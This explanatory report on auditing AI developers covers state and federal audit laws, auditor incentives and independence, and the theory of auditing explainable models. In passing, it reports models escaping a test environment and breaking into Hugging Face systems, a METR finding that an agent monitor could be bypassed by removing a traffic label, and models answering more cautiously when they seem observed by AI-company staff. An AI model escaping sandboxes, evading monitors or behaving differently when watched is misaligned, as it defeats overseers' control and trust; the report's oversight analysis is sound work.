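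From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require annual audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the terms. The developer must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, but may require the auditor to read it on site and take no copies. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version.

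The auditor's main task is to check whether the developer follows the safety framework that the law requires it to write. The developer decides much of what goes into that framework, so a developer that commits to little can pass easily. The developer also makes the redactions to the audit report. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. An official who suspects that a developer has redacted an embarrassing finding as a trade secret may have trouble checking.

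The maximum fine is only $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the larger fine is at most 0.6% of the revenue of any company the law covers. In the earlier example, a three-week delay to a new chatbot cost $42 million in sales. A developer might still obey to avoid bad publicity, but the fine alone wouldn't be reason enough to wait for the auditor.

The revenue threshold exempts small firms, but it also exempts rich research companies that sell almost nothing, so Safe Superintelligence would probably avoid both this law and market pressure. A developer that learns to build equally capable models with less computing power could also avoid the law.

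A federal proposal is much stricter. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require large developers to hire a federally licensed auditor within a year and have an audit every six months. Its revenue and computing thresholds match those in Illinois. The auditor would send the report directly to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and would have seven days to warn the center if an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

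The federal auditor would also have to judge whether the developer's safety measures are good enough, which the draft defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This would keep a developer from passing an audit just by following a weak safety framework, but nobody knows how to do the calculation. An auditor would have to compare, say, faster drug research with a small chance that the model helps someone make a biological weapon, and two honest auditors could disagree completely.

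The draft would also reduce one risk of cooperating with officials. Governments could not regulate an activity using information about it that a company gave the federal centre under its general duties. But the centre could still refer problems that auditors found to the Attorney General, so a company with serious violations would have little protection.

A second California law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates the auditors. The state must set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove them from the register. The law doesn't require companies to buy audits, but it could make superficial audits harder to sell if officials investigate complaints properly.

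Virginia has only ordered a study of whether to license such auditors. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) made the study due by 1 November 2026. Still, these laws can put pressure on companies before they require anything. In September, MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, called California's two laws a first step towards future audit requirements.

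### Whether audits should be compulsory

Opponents of compulsory audits argue that the standards aren't ready. If a law requires a poor test now, companies will spend money on passing it, and the test may be hard to replace later. Qualified auditors are also scarce. Latham & Watkins note that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI researchers may have no audit experience or lack the independence that the Illinois law requires. If a law suddenly requires many companies to find an auditor, some will buy whatever audit is available. Every company could then be certified without anyone learning anything from the audits, as in the last row of the table on empty audits.

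A compulsory $600,000 audit could also ruin a start-up with a harmless product. When audits are compulsory, outsiders cannot tell which companies would have volunteered, as Lennox found with British company accounts. Lawmakers could preserve some of this information by requiring only a basic audit, so that a careful developer could still stand out by choosing a deeper one.

The main argument for compulsory audits is that the companies that most need auditing can opt out of voluntary ones. A developer can sell to less demanding customers, go without insurance, and refuse to sign a pledge. Even fully sceptical buyers may give a company no reason to prove that its model is safe for other people, and better standards wouldn't change that, because the people at risk are not the ones paying.

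The case for compulsory audits is therefore strongest for a few large developers whose mistakes could kill people who never used their products. These developers can afford audits, and the available auditors could handle that many. The standards are still immature, which is a reason to start with what auditors can already check, such as whether a company kept its promises and reported its incidents, and to wait before asking them to certify that a model is safe. For the thousands of firms that sell ordinary AI products, a government could start by requiring each to publish whether it has had an audit, who did it and what the auditor examined. That would cost very little and would let customers and insurers see which firms had refused an audit.

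## How a voluntary audit can stay honest when the firm picks and pays the auditor

An audit that is easy to pass attracts more firms, but buyers learn less from it. Suppose again that firms' quality runs evenly from 0 to 100, and that an auditor certifies every firm above a published pass mark. If the mark is 50, half the firms pass, and buyers value those at 75 and the rest at 25. If the mark is 10, 90% pass, and buyers value those at 55 and the rest at 5. Either way, a certified firm can charge 50 more than an uncertified one, so firms will pay the same fee for a certificate. The auditor with the lower mark can sell almost twice as many certificates, even though buyers value a firm that passes its audit at only 5 more than the 50 they would assume if they knew nothing about the firm.

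A lenient auditor can therefore win more business even when buyers know how lenient the auditor is. AI auditors have no agreed pass mark, so buyers usually don't know this.

### How a firm can get an easier audit

A firm that dislikes one auditor's findings can hire another. Banks did this before the 2008 financial crisis, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a proposal for a system of AI auditors. They paid government-designated agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency went to another. Agencies ended up giving top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages.

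A firm can shop around for a clean report even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a lender's model is unfair, and a competent auditor has an 80% chance of noticing. If the lender hires three such auditors who make mistakes independently, the chance that at least one finds nothing is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The lender can then publish the clean report and withhold the others. A public register could prevent this if auditors had to enter each audit when they signed the contract, because customers would see that two reports were missing.

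The firm can also narrow the audit's scope. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an assessment of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and so has a commercial interest in stricter rules about who may do this work. The warning is still sound, and the White House accord does not set the scope of audits.

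An auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to please the firm. One with six AI developers as clients could lose a sixth of its business by offending one of them, a far larger share than an accountant with three hundred clients would lose. Selling the firm advice makes the conflict of interest worse, because an auditor who helped design a safeguard will hesitate to call it useless. For this reason, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

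Finally, the firm can control what the public reads. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. The investigators also couldn't query the model involved. They did publish a detailed report that described these limits.

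Charnock and colleagues also consider an exit clause, under which a developer could block the findings but would have to tell the public that the review took place. More developers would accept an audit on those terms. But readers might take the review as a good sign even when the developer had used the clause to hide a bad result.

### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment with polluting factories in India shows how much auditors' honesty can depend on who chooses and pays them. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly audit. Each factory hires a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and sends a report to the regulator.

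Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who cheated.

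Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half of them for four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
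- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

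The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges re-check some of these factories too, without telling the auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particles in the air, and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The re-checks found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

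The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories in the new one, so the drop can't be due only to better auditors joining the new system.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower for factories in the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator punished violations, because a truthful report mattered most to a factory that could expect a severe penalty. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and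 a half times the limit.

The size of the fall is uncertain because a few factories with extreme readings account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped these readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. They estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per factory and brings a benefit of $7,300, but they call both figures tentative.

Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, because every factory in the new system got all of them. When auditors in the new system began to be paid for accuracy, reported pollution jumped there and stayed flat in the old system. This suggests that the pay made auditors more truthful, but nobody had randomised its timing, so something else could have caused the jump.

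### What a voluntary scheme could copy

Re-checks would be the easiest part to copy. A chatbot company could agree in the contract that a second team will repeat a fifth of the auditor's tests, without saying which ones. The second team would soon catch an auditor who regularly invents results. If the auditor fakes ten tests and each has a 20% chance of being repeated, the chance that the second team repeats at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

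A company can also agree in advance to a fixed fee that is high enough to pay for the work. Random assignment is harder, because a developer won't share its secrets with just any auditor. It could name four auditors it trusts with them and let an outside body pick one at random. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as one surely does at a company that trains large AI models.

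Paying auditors for accuracy requires a right answer to compare their findings with. A second team can repeat the hacking exercises and see whether the scores agree, but it has no comparable way to measure whether managers take safety seriously.

A voluntary scheme would lack two things that helped in Gujarat: a legal requirement to be audited and a regulator that could shut down the worst polluters. Factories there also risked closure if they submitted no report, yet only about 70% submitted one, with little difference between the two audit systems. In a voluntary scheme, a chatbot company that expects a truthful report can decline the audit, and only customers or insurers could penalize it for doing so. Even if better audits made the reports accurate, the models might stay just as dangerous unless bad results had consequences.

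### Paying auditors when they find nothing

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) show in *Both Eyes Open* how paying auditors for each fault they find can go wrong. They add auditors, whom they call private regulators, to the race between AI developers that Han and colleagues studied. Careful auditing catches an unsafe company 60% of the time but costs the auditor 1 unit more than careless auditing, which catches nobody. A company that is caught must slow down to half the speed of a safe developer.

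Companies see how careful their auditor is before deciding how to behave. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are safe only if the auditor is careful.

Bova and colleagues compare two ways for a government to pay an auditor 1.2. Under a bounty, the auditor gets the money only if it catches an unsafe company. Under what they call vigilant incentives, the auditor gets the money first but has to return it if it misses an unsafe company. The table shows what the auditor earns after costs.

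| What the companies do | Bounty, careful auditor | Bounty, careless auditor | Vigilant, careful auditor | Vigilant, careless auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most. With a bounty, a careful auditor deters the companies from being unsafe, so it catches nobody and loses 1. The auditor then stops being careful, and the companies go back to being unsafe. A bigger bounty wouldn't help, because the careful auditor would still have nobody to catch. With vigilant incentives, a careful auditor keeps the 1.2 and earns 0.2 after costs, while a careless one must return the money.

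If careless auditors catch nobody, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of careful work. But this doesn't always work. If companies are always safe, a careless auditor earns 1.2 and a careful one 0.2, so auditors have a reason to be careless. If companies are always unsafe, a careful auditor loses money, partly because two companies are racing and the auditor has to catch both to keep the payment. Bova and colleagues simulated fifty auditors and fifty companies that tended to copy whoever earned most. The auditors stayed careless under bounties, while vigilant incentives made many, but not all, of them careful.

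Two of the assumptions are a problem for voluntary audits. The first is that every company must use an auditor and can't seek out a careless one. Without this rule, a company that planned to cut corners would choose the least careful auditor or none. The second is that the government discovers every fault an auditor misses, but a missed fault in a chatbot may go unnoticed for years.

A small change to the example shows how much this matters. Suppose someone discovers a miss only with probability *q*, and the payment is *g*. When companies behave only under a careful auditor, that auditor earns *g* − 1 and a careless one earns *g* × (1 − *q*) on average. Careful work pays better if

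*g* − 1 > *g* × (1 − *q*), which means *g* > 1/*q*.

If *q* is 20%, the payment has to be more than five times the extra cost of careful work. Re-checks and reliable incident reports raise *q*, which lowers the payment needed to keep the audit honest.

A voluntary scheme could hold part of the fee in a separate account for a year or two and release it only if no one finds a fault that the auditor should have caught. The auditor would need protection against unfair blame, because even a careful auditor in the model misses 40% of unsafe companies. The contract could base the decision on whether the auditor did the agreed tests properly, which an independent reviewer can judge from the records.

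### Rules about who may audit

Disclosing ties between auditor and client takes little effort. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies, requires audit firms to describe in writing any relationship that might affect their independence. They must do this before accepting a client and every year afterwards. AI auditors could do the same and publish their disclosures, including any free tokens, investments and former jobs.

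Readers of such a list still have to guess how much each tie matters. Stricter rules could bar evaluators from auditing a company in which they or their close family own shares, or make them wait before taking a job at a company they have audited. Charnock and colleagues object to excluding everyone who has ever had a connection with a leading developer, because so few people have the necessary skills. They propose managing most ties case by case.

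An outside body can also accredit auditors, confirming that they are competent and impartial. Desai recommends accreditation where appropriate, and California will have a public register of AI auditors by 2029. Accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors, but it does little about competent ones who have a reason not to audit properly. The auditors in Gujarat had certificates, and the rating agencies had government approval before 2008, but in both cases the client chose and paid them.

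Licensing could also do harm if one licence covered every kind of audit. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends approving auditors for particular kinds of work, so that an expert on AI tutors in schools could not automatically audit a model's hacking abilities. No organisation exists yet to grant these approvals, and there are no agreed criteria for them.

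### Standard terms and shared money

A standard contract settles difficult questions, such as who has editorial control and how the auditor is paid, before the firm knows what the auditor will find. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, has a standard, AEF-1, for third-party evaluations of developers' systems. Charnock and colleagues summarise the forum's proposed minimum conditions for auditors who work inside a company. Evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose their conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties with the developer. Their pay must not depend on the result.

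Charnock and colleagues would add a promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope, and a procedure for evaluators to request more access when they find something unexpected. Ready-made terms also save weeks of negotiation. A developer can refuse to sign them, but once a standard has a name, a hospital can ask for it, much as it would ask for a SOC 2 report.

The hospital would also need to see the contract. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) compared existing evaluation projects against AEF-1, but had to judge access and independence from outward signs because the contract terms were secret. A company could claim to follow AEF-1 and sign a side agreement that gives it a veto. Publishing the contract, with the price removed if necessary, would make that much riskier.

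Some critics think better terms won't be enough. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by a writer connected with the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluation groups claim to be independent of AI companies but are not, and that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from the companies. The second complaint is fair when a test ends with "we found no evidence of danger", since the company can then carry on as if someone had shown the model to be safe. An auditor can put the burden back on the company by asking it to make its case first, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research.

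The auditor's financial dependence on the firm is harder to fix by contract. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a pooled fund in which companies would pay fees to an administrator, who would choose the auditor and pay it in stages as the work is completed. The auditor would not earn more for a favorable result or for finding extra faults. A company could object to an auditor with a documented conflict of interest or without the right skills, but could not pick a replacement. Two of the paper's authors run an initiative that develops AI evaluation methods, a kind of work the fund would support.

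They want a law to make companies pay, because a voluntary fund can leave the body it supports dependent on the company. Meta put $130 million, meant to cover six years, into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about deleted posts. Meta cannot take this money back if it dislikes a decision, but the board depends on Meta to top up the trust. A few years of guaranteed income would still be much better for an auditor than worrying about next year's contract. The same yearly sum, almost $22 million, would pay for 36 basic AI audits at the top estimate of $600,000 each. Several developers could share that cost so that no single one could cut off the auditors' funding.

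METR relies on donations instead of fees from AI companies, but it still needs those companies to give it access to their systems, so a company that dislikes a report can punish METR by denying it access. A fund that paid auditors would have the same weakness unless the companies also promised access for several years.

### Inspecting the auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) checks accountants' work roughly as the engineering colleges checked auditors' work in Gujarat. It also decides who may audit public companies, investigates misconduct and sets fines. Its reviews cover parts of finished audits. A similar body for AI could review a random sample of audits, along with those where a mistake would be most dangerous and those that had drawn credible complaints. If a review found no support for an auditor's conclusion, the auditor would have to redo the work without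 pay. Auditors who failed repeatedly would lose new assignments.

Only a handful of developers build the most advanced AI, so an inspector could review every one of their audits rather than a random selection, the approach that makes sense for thousands of company accounts. The inspector could read the auditor's files at the developer's office, which would avoid making another set of confidential copies.

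In US financial auditing, the audited company still chooses and pays its auditor. When Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, it decided against compulsory rotation of auditors, although three former heads of the US securities regulator had testified in favour. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

Inspection may still help when a firm picks and pays its auditor, as in a voluntary AI audit. Duflo and colleagues found that at factories that kept this arrangement, audit firms reported more accurately if someone had recently re-checked one of their clients. They treat this evidence as tentative.

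Inspectors can become lenient too, and Duflo and colleagues warn that those who re-check audits might one day collude with auditors. The PCAOB has some protection because the law obliges companies to fund it. A voluntary inspector funded by its members' fees could end up like TRUSTe, which hardly ever withdrew a seal. Insurers and large customers would be better sponsors, since they lose money when an audit is wrong.

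### Auditors who work in the company's offices

Anthropic's decision to give outside evaluators desks and laptops set off a dispute in September 2026 about whether those evaluators can stay independent. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who enjoy Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both may have a business interest in how companies arrange audits, because Chiodo has worked as an auditor and Edwards directs a consultancy.

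The best reply to concerns about a firm picking and paying its auditor is that an auditor working inside the firm can find problems an outsider might miss. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one setting removed the label and let an agent work unobserved. METR noted that some of the weaknesses it found would have been very hard to spot without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

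Charnock et al. suggest moving evaluators to a different company after a while, and having colleagues who don't work on site review their findings. Moving evaluators takes a lot of work because each newcomer has to learn the company's systems. Review by colleagues takes much less work and should come first.

US nuclear plants have at least two resident government inspectors each, and bank supervisors work permanently inside the largest American banks. These examples show that inspectors can do useful work among the people they inspect. They are weaker evidence that a voluntary auditor can stay independent, because a nuclear plant can't dismiss its inspectors, whereas Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR.

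Working as an insider may even change how models respond to the auditor. Krywko reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an auditor with a company account should repeat some tests from an ordinary customer's account.

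The sharpest disagreement was about redaction. Amodei promised to leave unfavourable findings in, but Chiodo thought that a company that reserves any right to hold things back has "already lost the game in terms of safety", and Edwards expected political and commercial interests to determine what was redacted. METR's November assessment gives them some support, because outsiders can't check whether the evidence Anthropic removed would have helped its rivals.

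However, few developers would let an auditor see their most sensitive systems if they had no right to redact the report, and a full report could show attackers where the weaknesses are. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend allowing redactions only on narrow grounds. They also recommend a detailed public report at least every three months, in which the evaluator explains whether the redactions affect the conclusions. An arbitrator who settles other disputes over the report could also rule on the redactions, after reading the full text in the developer's office.

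## Whether a transparent model shows an auditor where to look: the theory

An honest auditor still can't test everything. The lender's model may use hundreds of facts about each applicant, and the auditor may have three weeks to find out which of them lead to unfair refusals. Seeing why the model refuses people should make this search quicker. Researchers have worked out how much an explanation helps for a few simple kinds of model. Depending on the explanation, it can save anywhere from almost none of the work to nearly all of it. A dishonest firm can also invent explanations that mislead the auditor.

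### One explanation instead of 300 tests

Suppose an auditor suspects that the lender's model refuses people because of their district. With output-only access, the auditor can invent pairs of applicants who are identical except for the district, and see whether the model treats the two differently. If it does so for 1% of all possible pairs, the chance that *n* random pairs all show no difference is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 pairs. The auditor therefore needs about 300 pairs, or 600 invented applications, to be 95% sure of finding a difference.

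*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) proves that one truthful explanation can replace all these tests if the model is linear. A linear model multiplies each fact in the application by a fixed weight, adds up the results and approves everyone whose total is above a cutoff. The explanation must be a counterfactual, the smallest change to the application that would have changed the decision.

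Suppose the lender approves applicants who score above 50, and the score is

4 × income + 3 × district rating,

with income in tens of thousands of dollars and districts rated from 1 to 10. An applicant who earns $50,000 in a district rated 5 scores 35 and is 15 points short. Raising only the income would take another 3.75 units, or $37,500. A shorter route is to raise the income by 2.4 and the rating by 1.8, which also adds 15 points but covers a distance of only 3.

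On a graph with income on one axis and the district's rating on the other, everyone who scores exactly 50 lies on a straight line. The shortest route from a point to that line meets it at a right angle, so in a linear model the changes along it are always in proportion to the weights. Here, the changes of 2.4 and 1.8 are in the ratio 4 to 3, just like the weights. If the district's rating had no weight, the shortest route would change only the income, so the auditor only has to check whether the counterfactual changes the rating.

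The same argument works for a model with five hundred facts instead of two. The changes also show the relative weight of every fact, so an auditor who came to check the district might notice that the model gives even more weight to the applicant's type of phone. In this case, a transparent model does show the auditor where to look.

The proof works only with the exact nearest counterfactual, though. A lender that wants to give useful advice might tell the applicant to earn $37,500 more, since applicants can't change their district's rating. This advice is true, but an auditor who took it for the nearest counterfactual would wrongly conclude that the district doesn't matter. Even the nearest counterfactual shows only that the model uses the district, so the auditor still has to judge whether that is unfair.

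### True explanations that reveal little

Another kind of explanation, called an anchor, describes a group of similar applicants who would all get the same decision. Suppose a model approves everyone above some income, and the auditor wants to find the cutoff. The auditor asks about an applicant who earns $60,000, and the lender replies that it approves everyone earning between $60,000 and $90,000. This is true, but the auditor could have worked it out from the approval alone, and still doesn't know whether the cutoff is $20,000 or $59,000.

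The method of Yadav and colleagues needs about as many queries with the least helpful anchors as it would without any explanation, and it needs more queries when the model uses more facts. Typical anchors were more useful in a test on American income data, where they let the auditor estimate a linear model's weights more accurately with less than half as many queries.

A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether the applicant has ever missed a payment, in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. The natural explanation of a decision is the applicant's path through the tree. If the path includes the district, the auditor has found that the tree uses it. Otherwise, the auditor changes one of the applicant's answers to explore another branch. In the worst case, the district appears only on the last branch the auditor tries, so the number of queries grows with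 the size of the tree.

Yadav and colleagues then audited trees built from real data, 1,000 times each. The table shows the average number of queries it took to find that a tree used a particular fact.

| Data and fact under suspicion | Nodes in the tree | Queries with paths | Queries with random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, gender | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Income, gender (larger tree) | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
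| Credit card default, gender | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit card default, gender (larger tree) | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Land cover, wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

The paths saved most of the work in every case, though random tests were already quick for the land-cover tree. But all of these trees used the fact in question. To be sure that a tree never uses gender, an auditor who sees only paths would still have to explore every branch, while one with a copy of the tree could search it for the word "gender".

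### Flexible models leave more room to cheat

A simple model also limits what a firm can change after the audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a firm that tells the auditor what type of model it uses and then answers the auditor's questions. Afterwards, the firm may switch to any other model of the same type that gives the same answers to those questions, so repeating them would not reveal the change. The auditor wants to know how far the firm could have moved the gap in approval rates between two groups.

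An auditor can learn more from two well-chosen questions than from a hundred random ones. Suppose the lender's model has only an income cutoff. If it refuses someone with $39,900 and approves someone with $40,100, the cutoff must lie between those incomes, and the lender can't change its decision for anyone outside that range without contradicting those answers.

Now suppose the model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of decisions. The lender has 1,000 applicants, half from the north of the city and half from the south, and the auditor checks 50 from each half. The lender could later approve all 450 remaining northerners and refuse all 450 remaining southerners, or do the reverse. The gap between the northern and southern approval rates can therefore vary by 180 percentage points, out of a possible 200. This range is the same whichever 50 people the auditor checks in each half, because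 the auditor can't infer anyone else's decision from theirs. Godinot and colleagues call this theorem "No need to aim", since no way of choosing whom to check protects the auditor against such a model better than picking people at random.

Most real models are somewhere in between. Godinot and colleagues tested linear models, small neural networks, decision trees and boosted trees (many small trees whose results the model adds up), with hundreds of settings. They used three data sets, on students, criminal defendants and incomes, and let the auditor check 10% of the people in each. The more flexible the model, the more room the firm had to change the gap after the audit. On the student and income data, the firm could change the gap to almost any value with the most flexible models. The effect was smaller on the defendant data, where none of the models could fit arbitrary patterns well.

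A firm that chose its settings only to predict accurately usually ended up with a model that was easy to audit. But a firm that chose the settings that made its model hardest to audit lost less than 1% in accuracy in 10 of the 12 combinations of model type and data set. Customers would hardly notice the difference, and knowing the type of model wouldn't protect the auditor against such a firm. If a lender uses a much more flexible model than it needs for accurate predictions, the auditor should ask why.

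These tests covered only yes-or-no decisions based on tables of data. A chatbot's model is far more flexible, so auditing it is probably even harder. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators should have access to more than a model's outputs. An auditor who kept a copy of the lender's model could compare it with the one in use later to see whether the lender had switched models.

### Whether to require simple models

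If flexible models are hard to audit, a government could require lenders to use simple ones. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) argues that this would often leave both the lender and the regulator worse off.

In the theory, a regulator can take in only a short summary of a lender's model. The summary approximates the model's predictions with a weighted sum of five facts about each borrower. The regulator can require the lender to use a model so simple that the summary describes it completely. Or it can allow a complex model and dictate only the weights in the summary, which leaves the lender free to decide everything the summary doesn't capture.

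The choice of the five facts affects which problems a summary can reveal. A general summary uses the facts that best predict repayment, such as how often a borrower has paid late. A targeted summary uses the facts most closely related to the regulator's concern. If the concern is a gap between ethnic groups, these are the facts that best predict a borrower's group, such as the average limit on their credit cards. A lender's model might treat late payments fairly but still create a gap through credit limits, which only the targeted summary would show.

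Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 American credit files, each with 518 variables, of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's complex model was a set of boosted trees. They assumed the lender would approve everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%, and compared approval rates for minority and other applicants. The prediction error in the table is the average squared error, so lower is better.

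| What the regulator requires | Approval gap (percentage points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Complex model, limits on a general summary | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex model, limits on a targeted summary | Almost 0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple model, lender chooses the weights | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple model, regulator chooses the weights | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

The complex model with limits on a targeted summary had a smaller gap than either simple model and predicted repayment better. The simple models also removed most of the gap, and their main drawback was less accurate prediction. Blattner and colleagues write in their introduction that a very simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 percentage point, but their detailed results show that 1.0 point is the gap that remained under the regulator's simple model.

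"Simple" here means a model with five variables, which is a severe restriction. A linear model with all 518 had an error of 0.0959, almost as low as the boosted trees. A regulator who can take in only five numbers would find it no easier to understand than the trees, but an auditor with a computer can check 518 weights, and one truthful counterfactual would reveal their relative sizes. Requiring linear models could therefore reduce a lender's accuracy much less than the table suggests. Blattner and colleagues do not report how large the approval gap would be with the 518-variable linear model.

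Targeting the summary also doesn't always help much. In a second test, the regulator worried about borrowers who might default in a recession. The targeted summary did only slightly better than the general one, because both relied on similar facts about missed payments and unpaid debts.

Blattner and colleagues also work out when the regulator should require a fully simple model. It should do so only if the part of the disagreement between lender and regulator that the summary fails to capture is larger than the error a simple model makes in imitating the regulator's ideal model.

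Suppose the disagreement is 10 in squared error, and a simple model would miss the regulator's ideal by 6. If the summary captures 80% of the disagreement, 2 is left, which is less than 6, so the regulator should allow a complex model. If it captures 20%, 8 is left, and the regulator should require a simple one. Requiring a simple model is therefore better when the lender's aims differ greatly from the public's, the difference is hard to summarise, and a simple model predicts almost as well as a complex one.

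A simple model can even create a conflict that wouldn't otherwise exist. Suppose a software company and a hospital agree on how likely each patient is to be ill, but the hospital treats more elderly people than the company had in its data. A flexible model can be accurate for both young and old patients, so it suits both sides. A very simple model has to give up accuracy for some patients, and the company and the hospital will disagree about which ones.

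A voluntary auditor has less power than this regulator and can't dictate any weights, but can still choose a summary to fit the suspicion. An auditor who just asks the lender for "the five most important factors" will probably get a list of facts about late payments, however the model uses districts.

### Checking whether an explanation is true

These results assume that the firm tells the truth. If the lender answers the auditor using a different model from the one it uses for customers, its answers and explanations may still be consistent with each other. Yadav and colleagues see no way for the auditor to detect this from the answers alone. They suggest that the lender give its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the auditor's questions instead.

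Suppose the lender's decisions are real but its explanations may be false. In the earlier example, it could hide the role of the district by claiming that the nearest counterfactual was $37,500 more income. The auditor can easily confirm that the model would approve an applicant with that income, but it is harder to find out whether a smaller change would have been enough. Yadav and colleagues propose testing the model on random applicants who differ from the original by less than the claimed change. The model would approve about 5% of them, so 57 tests would have a 95% chance of exposing the lie. If the model used hundreds of facts about each applicant instead of two, random tests would hardly ever find one it would approve.

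An auditor who knows that the model is linear has a quicker check. The applicant with $37,500 more income only just passes, so if the auditor lowers the district rating by one point and the model refuses the loan, the district must matter. The auditor can also find a borderline applicant without the lender's explanation, by taking one refused and one approved applicant and repeatedly testing the point halfway between the nearest refusal and the nearest approval. Ten such tests and one change to the district in each direction would usually show whether the district matters. Much of the reduction in testing, compared with 300 pairs, therefore comes from knowing that the model is linear.

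Checking an anchor can take more test applicants than the anchor saves. Suppose the lender says that 98% of the applicants in a group would get the same answer. Checking that figure to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 test applicants for a single anchor, according to the formula Yadav and colleagues use. Checking it to within ten points takes only about 185, but then the auditor would miss smaller lies. Yadav and colleagues recommend that an auditor who expects lies ignore the anchors and test random pairs.

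Customers who want to check explanations together have an even harder task, because they can't choose which applicants to test and can only pool the decisions and explanations they received. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies explanations that give a simple rule for cases similar to the customer's own. The group can check such a rule only if it includes other customers the rule applies to.

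If each rule covers 1% of customers, a pool of 1,000 people will contain about ten for each rule, but if each covers one customer in a million, the pool must contain ten million people. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, in general, the amount of data needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of cases a rule covers. With much less data, any method of checking will be wrong at least a third of the time for some models and explanations.

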